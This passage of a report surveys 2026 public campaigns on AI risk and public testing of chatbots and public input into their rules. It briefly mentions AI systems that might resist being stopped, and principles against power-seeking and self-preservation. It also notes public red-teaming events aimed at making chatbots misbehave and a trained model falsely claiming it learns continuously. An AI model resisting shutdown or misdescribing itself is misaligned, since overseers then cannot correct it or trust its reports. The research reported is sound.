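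Another Ekō petition, *Say No To Reckless AI* (2026), claims that some powerful systems are "explicitly designed to resist being stopped". Ekō gives no evidence for this. AI safety researchers mostly worry instead that a model might resist being stopped without anyone having designed it to.

A petition about one specific decision is easier to judge. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, and Common Sense Media's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate* describes a petition against it. The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1, but many state officials had also objected, so nobody can say how much the signatures contributed. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Petition Urges Democratic AI Commission to Oppose Preemption* describes a later campaign against preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Over 3,000 of its signatures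 came from the districts of the three politicians who chair the commission. That is only about one resident in 750, but the chairs can recognise the signers as their own constituents.

| Petition | What signers want | Signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Human Statement | AI that stays under human control | 340,000 (September 2026) |
| Common Sense Media and partners | No ten-year moratorium on state AI laws | More than 60,000 |
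| Americans for Responsible Innovation and partners | No preemption of state AI laws | Over 25,000 |
| Woolley, on Parliament's website | A global ban on superintelligence | 63 (June 2026) |

A petition also produces a mailing list. Ekō tells signers on its form that it will keep them updated about similar campaigns, and they have to unsubscribe to stop the messages. The addresses may be more useful than the signatures to an organisation that wants people to do something harder later.

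Organisations' requests to lawmakers are more specific than the petitions they ask the public to sign. A 16 September letter to the Senate, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), requests binding safety standards set by the government, compulsory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. The Future of Life Institute and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, both signed it. They call these measures a minimum, but the letter doesn't mention a ban or a slowdown, which both organisations' public campaigns have asked for.

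### Team Human

The Team Human campaign began on 3 October 2026. Its signers endorse a statement that AI is moving faster than people's ability to control it, and "call for a global slowdown through international agreements". According to Diario TI, the founders are Mario Joos, Oliver Gilpin and Drew Spartz of Species. The Center for AI Safety supports it and has promised to deliver the signatures.

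Team Human's *#TeamHuman* sets out a more detailed plan. Governments would track the specialised chips that frontier AI needs, as they track the ingredients of nuclear weapons, and restrict how and when companies build new systems. The United States, China and other major countries would agree to slow down together, and a watchdog modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would monitor them. Signers endorse only the short statement, so a politician who receives the list can't tell how many of them want chip tracking.

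The creators' reasons for signing vary even more. Joseph's Machines cites the attack on Hugging Face, which fits the demand well. Lindsay Nikole signed to protect the environment, and Jenny Hoyos signed to fight misinformation. A slowdown might limit the electricity that future models use, but people can already produce plenty of misinformation with existing models.

The website advertises "creators with 300M+ subscribers". That number is the sum of every participating channel's subscribers, so a person who follows Mark Rober, Kurzgesagt and MinuteEarth is counted three times. Rober alone has 83.1 million subscribers, so the channels could have anywhere from about 83 million different subscribers, if everyone who follows the other channels also follows him, to the full 300 million, if no audiences overlap. Both figures count accounts, some of which are no longer used.

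Subscribing to a channel also doesn't imply support for the campaign, since most people presumably subscribed for engineering stunts, science animations or games long before it existed. To sign, they would have to see a video about the campaign, watch far enough to hear the request, visit the website and fill in the form. The Center for AI Safety names Nikole, Kyle Hill and Species among those who published videos for the launch. Hill's 2.83 million subscriptions are about 1% of the total. If one subscription in a thousand led to a signature, the campaign would have 300,000 signatures, slightly fewer than Ekō had in September.

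The number of signatures doesn't appear to be public. In its press release of 8 October, the Center for AI Safety gave the subscriber total but no signature total, and said it "will deliver" the signatures to legislators. Team Human promised to deliver them in Washington and Brussels "this fall", but nobody seems to have reported a delivery by early December. The form asks for a postal code so that each signature can be sent to the signer's own representative, which should make it more influential than a name on a global list.

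Team Human says that creators were not paid to join. According to Diario TI, it also discloses that the Center for AI Safety separately sponsors videos about AI safety, which creators must label. The same creator can therefore be paid by the center for a video and also endorse its campaign without payment.

Team Human cites other campaigns as allies, though their demands differ. By 6 October, 1,386 employees of AI companies had signed Pacing the Frontier, an open letter from July. They want the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political means of slowing AI down. Someone could sign the letter without wanting a slowdown now.

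### Advertisements, a documentary and a song contest

In February 2026 the Future of Life Institute launched Protect What's Human, an $8 million US advertising campaign. One of its 60-second advertisements is about whether the next generation will grow up with the friends, teachers and first dates "that shaped us". Another is a tribute to the hands that built America and ends with the words "Protect what's human, regulate AI." Combs quotes no mention of extinction from either. One endorser, Megan Garcia, had sued Google and Character.ai over the suicide of her son, who had talked at length with a chatbot.

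This fits the Seismic Foundation's ranking of messages, in which jobs and children did best and extinction did worst. Chen and Abramovitch gave a rough price for a Super Bowl advertisement of about eight viewer-minutes per dollar. At that price, $8 million would pay for 64 million viewings of a one-minute advertisement if the institute spent it all on airtime. Combs wrote at the launch, too early to report whether anybody changed their mind or contacted a politician. "Regulate AI" also doesn't specify which regulation viewers should ask for.

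*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* is a feature-length documentary about AI from the producers of *Everything Everywhere All at Once*. Its director, Daniel Roher, started making it because his wife was six months pregnant and he wanted to know whether it was a terrible time to have a child. Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, appears in the film. He told Shapira, host of the podcast Doom Debates, that he hoped it would reach people in Kentucky, Louisiana and Kansas who find the subject too technical. According to Shapira, Harris's previous film, *The Social Dilemma*, reached 100 million people.

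The makers of *The AI Doc* send viewers to a website called The AI Doc Get Involved, where they can "demand a seat at the table". Shapira worried that people agree with discussions like these and leave thinking it's a crazy world, and that their concern then "kind of dissipates". He wanted to lead them to one policy, an off button for AI. The Siliconversations video that produced one email for every 40 views suggests he is right to want a single request, although sending an email takes seconds and an off button isn't something viewers can install themselves.

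Other campaigners have shown films to much smaller but more powerful audiences. PauseAI's *We screened an AI safety documentary in Parliament* describes one such screening. Lawmakers can act on a film directly, but they probably need a reason to think their voters care.

The Center for AI Safety and HiiiWAV, an organisation in Oakland, also offered $25,000 in prizes for songs about life with AI. The winner, "The Bluebirds" by Sasha Allen, is about what people lose when machines make art. Second prize went to a song about handing over more and more of one's life to AI, and only the third-placed song is about what happens when people build something they can't control. HiiiWAV's co-founder Bosko Kante said that listeners who had never read an AI safety report "understood exactly what's at stake", but nobody tested their understanding.

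From 6 to 8 October the center also co-hosted an invitation-only retreat in Los Angeles for actors, creators, philanthropists and entertainment executives. If the retreat works, its results will appear months or years later in films and programmes, with little evidence that a campaign influenced them.

### Who comes to the protests

Protesting takes more effort than signing a petition, so a smaller crowd can show stronger feeling, but the crowds have been very small. In March 2026, a few dozen to a couple of hundred people gathered outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco for Stop the AI Race, a group founded by Michaël Trazzi. They were mostly men and nearly all white, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Many carried signs that only insiders would understand, such as "PAUSE IS DEMANDED if you aren't CONSISTENTLY CANDID", a reference to the OpenAI board's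 reason for firing Sam Altman in 2023. Some AI-generated coverage instead showed a dense crowd with a "SAVE OUR JOBS" banner, which is plausibly what a bigger protest would look like.

The summer's incidents and the executives' warnings don't seem to have made the protest crowds much larger. On 14 November about 150 people gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters (Enikos' *Stop The AI Race*, based on an AFP dispatch). The organisers had announced rallies in about 20 cities, including Paris, Montreal and Berlin. In London, where more than 300 people had marched in February, Pause AI UK drew "hundreds" in November (Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*).

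The protesters' demands have changed with their targets. In February and March they wanted the heads of AI companies to support a pause if the other companies paused too. In November the San Francisco protesters wanted the American and Chinese presidents, who were about to meet in Shenzhen, to negotiate a treaty banning superintelligence. Zack M. Davis, a former software engineer, explained that if only Anthropic slows down, OpenAI takes the lead, and if only the United States slows down, China does. This is a sensible reason to ask for a treaty, but it also means that the 150 protesters were appealing to two presidents, and the Chinese president does not answer to American voters.

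Katia Bravo, a student at Berkeley, told AFP that people may hear the movement as a whisper, but that many people whispering together make a lot of noise.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026 somebody threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. Officers reportedly found a manifesto in his backpack with the names and home addresses of other AI executives, and he had written online about the existential risk from AI. These are allegations from the days after the arrest, and his motive was for the court to decide. Within 48 hours police also arrested two people on suspicion of shooting at the house, then released them pending investigation. Neither had any reported connection with the 20-year-old.

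The man had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over a couple of years. Anyone can join such a server, so the messages show that he was interested in the group but don't show that it encouraged him. PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment".

Transformer suggests that the attack may have been a foreseeable result of raising the alarm before building a movement that could channel people's fear into politics. This is speculation based on a single case. A larger movement would give frightened people more to do, but it would also have more members, a very small number of whom might be violent. Much of the online applause for the attack came from outside the AI safety world, whose members quickly condemned it.

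### Would a broader movement want the same things?

For years AI safety organisations deliberately avoided the public because they thought that closed meetings achieved more and that publicity could start a race to build the systems they feared. According to Transformer, this worry "wasn't paranoia", since Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence* partly motivated the founding of OpenAI. But their absence left room for industry lobbyists and populist politicians. In a survey of 17 prominent AI safety experts about the field's mistakes, the main complaints were overly theoretical arguments and insularity.

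Transformer's remedy is to start with what people already dislike about AI, such as job losses and surveillance. "It doesn't mean that they don't believe in Skynet," the murderous computer system in *The Terminator*, said Alex McCoy of the campaign group Humans First. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments give him some support, since people in them worried about both catastrophe and present harms.

A bigger movement could win something other than what AI safety advocates want. People who join because of a data centre may leave when the developer withdraws the plan. Transformer accepts that AI safety advocates would have to give up some control of their message, and for somebody who thinks extinction is likely, that is a lot to give up for a larger crowd. But a few hundred marchers have little bargaining power on their own.

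### Criticisms and replies

Garbage Day's *They want you to be scared of AI* dismisses September's talk of a slowdown as "stupid marketing nonsense". It argues that executives have learned that predicting doom raises money, often from investors who belong to the same small community of believers. This may be partly true of executives, but it doesn't explain campaigners, who have no AI company to promote, or Bostrom's warnings, which were published before OpenAI existed.

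Senator Bernie Sanders answers the charge of alarmism differently in Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026), saying that his critics are asking the public to trust the decency of the billionaires who own AI companies. That is effective in a speech, but a person can distrust billionaires and still doubt that AI will kill everyone. Fight for the Future's *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026) treats these as separate questions. Evan Greer, who directs the digital rights group, thinks the public can't trust what executives say but should believe that their technology is dangerous.

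Greer also wants companies to answer for the harm they have already done. Critics often accuse the AI safety movement of neglecting such harm, but recent campaigns do mention it. Team Human's website lists scams, deepfakes and artists competing with copies of themselves before human extinction. However, its only demand is to slow down new AI, which would do little for an artist whose work a company has already copied. The September letter to the Senate comes closer to covering both present harms and future risks, because it recommends further protections for children who use chatbots and was signed by organisations such as Common Sense Media and Consumer Reports.

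The complaint about **concentrated funding** has more substance. The Future of Life Institute paid for Protect What's Human, convened the meeting behind the Pro-Human AI Declaration and published the superintelligence statement. The Center for AI Safety backs Team Human, the song contest and the Los Angeles retreat. Many seemingly separate campaigns therefore depend heavily on two organisations. Neither hides its part, and the unions and churches that signed the declaration have members of their own. But anyone who judges public concern by the number of campaigns will overestimate it.

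### Campaigns on the other side

Venture capitalists and AI executives support Leading the Future, a network of political groups that has reported raising more than $75 million and claims to have raised $140 million. The lower figure is about nine times the cost of the Protect What's Human campaign, though it covers a whole organisation. The network can spend its money directly on elections, whereas a petition's influence depends on how politicians expect its signers to vote.

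AI companies also try to win over creators. Cobb (2026), in *Creators and Platforms Are Grappling With AI Usage in Real Time*, reports a backlash in August against creators who had joined a retreat that OpenAI sponsored. Audiences may object more when creators take money from an AI company than when they take it from the company's critics.

Opponents of regulation also need public support less than its supporters do, because they mostly want Congress not to regulate AI, and the White House has already tried to weaken state AI laws.

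### What has changed in politics

ControlAI asks politicians to back its calls for stronger safeguards. IBTimes UK's *From #AISlop to Parliament* reports the group's claim that more than 100 British parliamentarians from several parties support it. Unlike most people who sign petitions, parliamentarians can vote on bills, but backing a campaign is easier than voting against their own party.

Democrats won both houses of the US Congress in November 2026. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), more than half of voters told NBC's exit pollsters that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. The question combined AI with data centres, and some of those voters were probably thinking about their electricity bills. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, guesses that AI was the fourth or fifth most important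 cause of the swing. Even that would be a large change, since almost nobody named AI when Gallup asked about the country's most important problem.

Since the election, more than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Representative Lori Trahan is also rewriting a bill on frontier AI so that it would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, which is close to what the September letter requested. The timing is consistent with the campaigns having had an effect, but the Hugging Face attack, the executives' warnings and the election happened in the same months, and any of them could explain these developments.

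Passing a strong law remains difficult. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, where Democrats will have 56 seats. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, where Democrats will have at least 259 seats, so supporters would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. Wiblin expects narrower measures, such as whistleblower protection and mandatory incident reports, to do better.

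Some groups have gone to court instead, where a judge has to respond no matter how few people support the case. In November, Public Citizen and three other organisations asked a San Francisco court to stop five companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, from developing and releasing new models. According to Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech's Advanced, Unregulated, and 'Insane' AI*, they use warnings from the companies' own executives as evidence. Their complaint also alleges that the models are "black boxes" that the companies don't fully understand.

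Sanders announced on 2 December that he plans to reintroduce a bill in January that would ban superintelligent AI and pause work on other advanced systems until new safety rules exist. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already said that the company was halting development of its most advanced models, according to Common Dreams. His stated reason was the fear that people could lose control of the technology. The protesters outside Anthropic's office in March had wanted a pause only if every company joined in.

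## Public testing of AI systems and public input into their rules

Anyone who uses a chatbot can notice when it gives a bad answer, though few people can judge whether a company should halt its next model. Some researchers and companies ask non-experts to look for harmful behaviour or to say how a chatbot should behave. Both tasks need less training than explaining what a neuron in a model does, and a developer who takes part can act on the results without waiting for a petition or a new law.

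### Users who notice problems

Researchers audit a system by querying it many times and working out from its answers how it behaves and whom it could harm. Ordinary users sometimes do this on their own. *Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021) collects 15 cases in which people detected or investigated biased or harmful behaviour on platforms they already used. In a well-known example from 2020, Twitter users suspected that the site's automatic cropping favoured white faces over black ones, and posted test pictures to see which face the preview would keep. Twitter ran its own tests, found a small bias and largely stopped cropping pictures automatically the following year.

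The researchers looked for prominent cases, so their collection can't show how often users raise a problem and get no response. But users seem to find problems that specialists miss. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) cites behavioural studies in which users noticed harms that expert audits had not detected. Experts can test only for the problems they think of, and may never use a system in the way that causes the harm.

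A company can easily dismiss one complaint as a fluke, so users also need a way to report problems and group similar ones. *End-User Audits* (Lam, Gordon and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool for this. A user rates a small number of online comments, and the tool predicts how that person would rate thousands more. It then shows the topics on which the person and an automatic moderation system disagree most, and helps the person write a report. The 17 people without technical training who tested it found both known faults and some that experts had seldom reported.

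### Public testing events

In August 2023, more than 2,000 people at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, tried to make chatbots from several leading companies misbehave. Developers usually leave this kind of testing, called red teaming, to their staff or hired specialists. *Reality Check* (2025) recommends public red teaming as a complement to expert work because members of the public may find failures that specialists don't anticipate, such as those that appear only in some languages or cultures.

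*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes three later events that the nonprofit Humane Intelligence organised with public bodies.

| Event | Who took part | What they tested |
|---|---|---|
| Online pilot with the US standards agency NIST, September–October 2024 | 457 adults living in the United States | A meal planner, a travel adviser and a film and TV guide |
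| CAMLIS security conference, October 2024 | A team chosen from the pilot's 30 highest scorers | Office software from four owners who had applied |
| Singapore challenge, late 2024 | Participants from nine countries | Bias in different languages and cultures |

In the online pilot, people tried to get harmful food advice from the meal planner, mistakes or nonsensical plans from the travel adviser, and spoilers from the film guide. Any adult resident could enrol, but the organisers invited people including AI researchers, security professionals and lawyers, so the 457 participants probably knew much more about AI than the average American. The organisers picked the highest scorers for the conference, which made that group more skilled and less like the public.

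NIST had also chosen the three scenarios, so someone worried about how a chatbot treats lonely teenagers could only look for dangerous recipes, bad itineraries and spoilers. Organisers need a common task to compare results, but setting one limits the main advantage of inviting the public, which is that they might think of new problems to look for.

Kennedy and colleagues say that the Singapore event produced data for building new tests and that the country's government is following up on the problems identified there, but they don't report that any developer fixed a fault as a result. Several of them work for Humane Intelligence and one works for the Singaporean agency that co-organised the event, so this is the organisers' view of their own events. As of October 2025, they thought few organisations had tried large-scale public testing.

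### From 1,127 statements to 75 principles

Anthropic trains Claude partly with a written list of principles, which it calls a constitution. During training, a model compares two answers and picks the one that better fits a principle, and these choices shape how Claude behaves. Developers also train models on the choices of paid raters. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal paper, points out that the public can understand and debate a written list more easily than raters' individual choices.

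In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which develops ways for the public to shape technology, let about 1,000 Americans draft a list of rules for an AI system. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the process.

A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults, who were meant to represent the country by age, gender, income and region. Participants also had to say they had recently read news about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because people in the pilots who hadn't done so often submitted off-topic statements. Huang and colleagues didn't expect this filter to bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT, but having heard of ChatGPT is a much weaker requirement than having recently read about generative AI and discussed it.

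The organisers invited participants on the website to "Help us pick rules for our AI chatbot!" and supplied 21 initial statements. Participants could agree with, disagree with or pass on each statement, and after 30 votes they could add their own for others to vote on. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 votes per participant.

CIP moderated the statements and kept 275. It removed duplicates, nonsense and insults, but also ideas that this kind of training couldn't carry out, such as "The AI should report illegal activity". The average participant had voted on at most about one in seven of the remaining statements.

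Polis, the software behind the website, then placed people who had voted alike close together on a map and divided them into two groups. Before the organisers removed invalid entries, the groups had 708 and 386 members. For each statement, the organisers multiplied the share of group A that agreed by the share of group B that agreed:

consensus score = P(agree | A) × P(agree | B)

Suppose group A has 700 people, group B has 300, and everyone votes on two invented statements.

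| Statement | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | Everyone | Consensus score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI should never discuss religion | 99% | 60% | 87.3% | 0.59 |
| The AI should say when it is unsure | 85% | 88% | 85.9% | 0.75 |

The statement about religion would win a simple vote, because group A is large and almost unanimously supports it. The statement about being unsure has the higher score, because low approval in either group lowers the score, no matter how small the group is. The real process required a score of about 0.72, so it would have included only the statement about being unsure.

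*Alignment as Jurisprudence* calls the process "a kind of rule by the majority", which isn't quite right, since a statement can fail even when a large majority supports it. But the score protects only people who vote differently enough to form a group of their own. If 10% of the people in each of two groups had a disability, and they all rejected a statement that everyone else supported, the statement would score 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and pass.

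Chance also affected the results. By a rough calculation, the smaller group cast only about 50 votes on an average statement, so its true level of support could easily have been 10 percentage points higher or lower. The organisers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95, a cut-off based on the number of distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution rather than on public opinion. They matched that number because they weren't sure the training would work with a very different list. Finally, they merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." This left 75 principles.

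Requiring agreement from both groups favours statements that hardly anyone would oppose. Under one of the 75 principles, the chatbot should choose the response with "the most good qualities", and under another, the response that is "most acceptable". The process dropped both a statement that put the common good above individual rights and one that put individual liberty first. Huang and colleagues present these as conflicting statements from the public, although both were among the 21 statements the organisers supplied. Leaving out both avoids a dispute, but a chatbot will still get questions on which the two values conflict, and the public's list gives no guidance on them.

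### What changed in the trained model

Huang and colleagues trained two small versions of Claude that differed only in their constitutions, one based on public input and the other written by Anthropic. About half the concepts in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public constitution put more emphasis on objectivity and on making the chatbot accessible to people with disabilities.

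The model trained on the public's list showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test, including disability and physical appearance. Anthropic called this difference "clear but small" in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), the blog post that preceded the paper. The two models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people who compared them found them about equally helpful.

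Anthropic's post also reports no significant difference in harmlessness. The later paper reports a barely statistically significant lead of 22 Elo points for Anthropic's list. That corresponds to winning about 53% of comparisons, so the public's list may have made the model very slightly less harmless.

Some individual answers changed more noticeably. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model with the public's list explained why it wasn't, while the other declined to give a view. But the public's model refused to tell a very scary story about death, and one of its principles favoured the response that was "least scary". Another principle favoured responses that showed learning from mistakes, presumably because the participants who supported it wanted a chatbot that improved. When the researchers asked this model whether it could learn new things, it claimed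 to be continuously learning and to get smarter as it saw more data, while the other model said that it couldn't learn after its initial training.

None of the tests measured how closely the model followed its principles. *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had yet to investigate this for any specific principle. The organisers also used the same training questions for both lists of principles. Anthropic later called this a likely mistake, because some of the public's principles may have been unrelated to those questions.

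### Asking people to rank answers

People can agree that a chatbot should be fair but disagree about which answer is fair. Huang and colleagues therefore thought that participants should have seen examples of a model's behaviour. OpenAI used examples in an international exercise, after pilot studies that also involved about 1,000 people.

For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries reviewed 5 to 20 prompts each on sensitive subjects. About a third lived in the United States, and all had to read English. They ranked four possible answers to each prompt and explained their choices. OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism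 of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% doesn't directly measure support for the Model Spec, which participants never had to read. OpenAI had previously trained the ranking model on human preference data, which may be partly why its rankings agreed with people's. The figure also depends on the prompts, which OpenAI selected.

OpenAI looked for possible changes to the Model Spec by having a model search the disagreements for patterns and a researcher read people's rankings and reasons. From one conversation, the researcher concluded that people would want a chatbot to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the model had missed. Internal reviewers then adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. They considered risks that participants hadn't been asked to weigh, such as whether a more permissive rule would make mass political manipulation easier.

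### Who could reject the public's answer

| | Collective Constitutional AI | OpenAI's consultation |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the question | Anthropic and CIP, though participants could add statements | OpenAI |
| Who could reject an answer | CIP as moderator, then Anthropic for its products | OpenAI's internal reviewers |
| Reported effect on a product's rules | One principle added for Claude 3 | Some changes to the Model Spec |
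| Did participants approve the final wording? | No | No |

Participants in Collective Constitutional AI had less influence over Anthropic's products than they were promised. The instructions said they would "play a part in the decision-making processes at a leading AI lab". Their principles shaped an experimental model, but most of the constitution for Claude 3, released in March 2024, was unchanged from the previous year. Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* reports one addition from the public's list, a principle about understanding people with disabilities and being accessible to them.

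In January 2026 Anthropic published a much longer constitution, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which credits several Claude models as contributors and acknowledges colleagues and external reviewers. In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, Abiri (2026) complains that the 79-page constitution never mentions the 2023 experiment and uses none of its lessons.

Both companies published their results and data, so participants could have looked up how their answers were used. Neither company describes contacting participants afterwards. Huang and colleagues identified people only by a random number, which protected their privacy but would have made it harder to report back to them.

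Abiri, a law professor, argues that a company can be open about its rules without democratic authority to set them. On this view, a consultation can make matters worse if it leaves people thinking the public decided something when the company kept the final say. He wants public institutions to settle the principles, possibly with citizens drafting them. His claim that Anthropic's product team ignored the experiment is slightly too strong, because of the disability principle, and a small reduction in bias is weak evidence that the public's rules were better. But his main argument doesn't depend on either point.

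The organisers concede much of this. Huang and colleagues say they tried not to present their results as the will of the American public, and warn that consulting people about a chatbot's principles could distract from decisions about how companies are run. OpenAI lists legitimacy among its study's limitations. CIP called the 2023 project a success but "necessarily imperfect", and cared more about showing that the process could work than about the model it produced. Anthropic says that publishing its newer constitution lets people tell intended from unintended behaviour and give useful feedback. Publication addresses concerns about secrecy but not Abiri's complaint about who decides the rules.

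Participants in both exercises also made quick individual judgements. In Anthropic's project, which the company described as "online deliberation", they voted on each other's statements without discussing them. Members of a citizens' assembly hear evidence and argue with one another before making recommendations. Huang and colleagues suggest adding discussion, and OpenAI says that people need more context and more time to weigh principles against each other.

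A developer has a safety reason to keep some control over the rules. Anthropic's 2023 constitution included principles against a model seeking power, preserving itself or copying itself. The public's list opposed controlling or threatening humans but didn't mention self-preservation, which few people outside AI safety would think to bring up. Adopting the public's list unchanged would have removed those principles. This is a good argument for combining the two lists, but it doesn't justify letting the company ignore the public's list. Anthropic could have promised beforehand to either adopt each principle that passed the vote or publish its reason for rejecting it.
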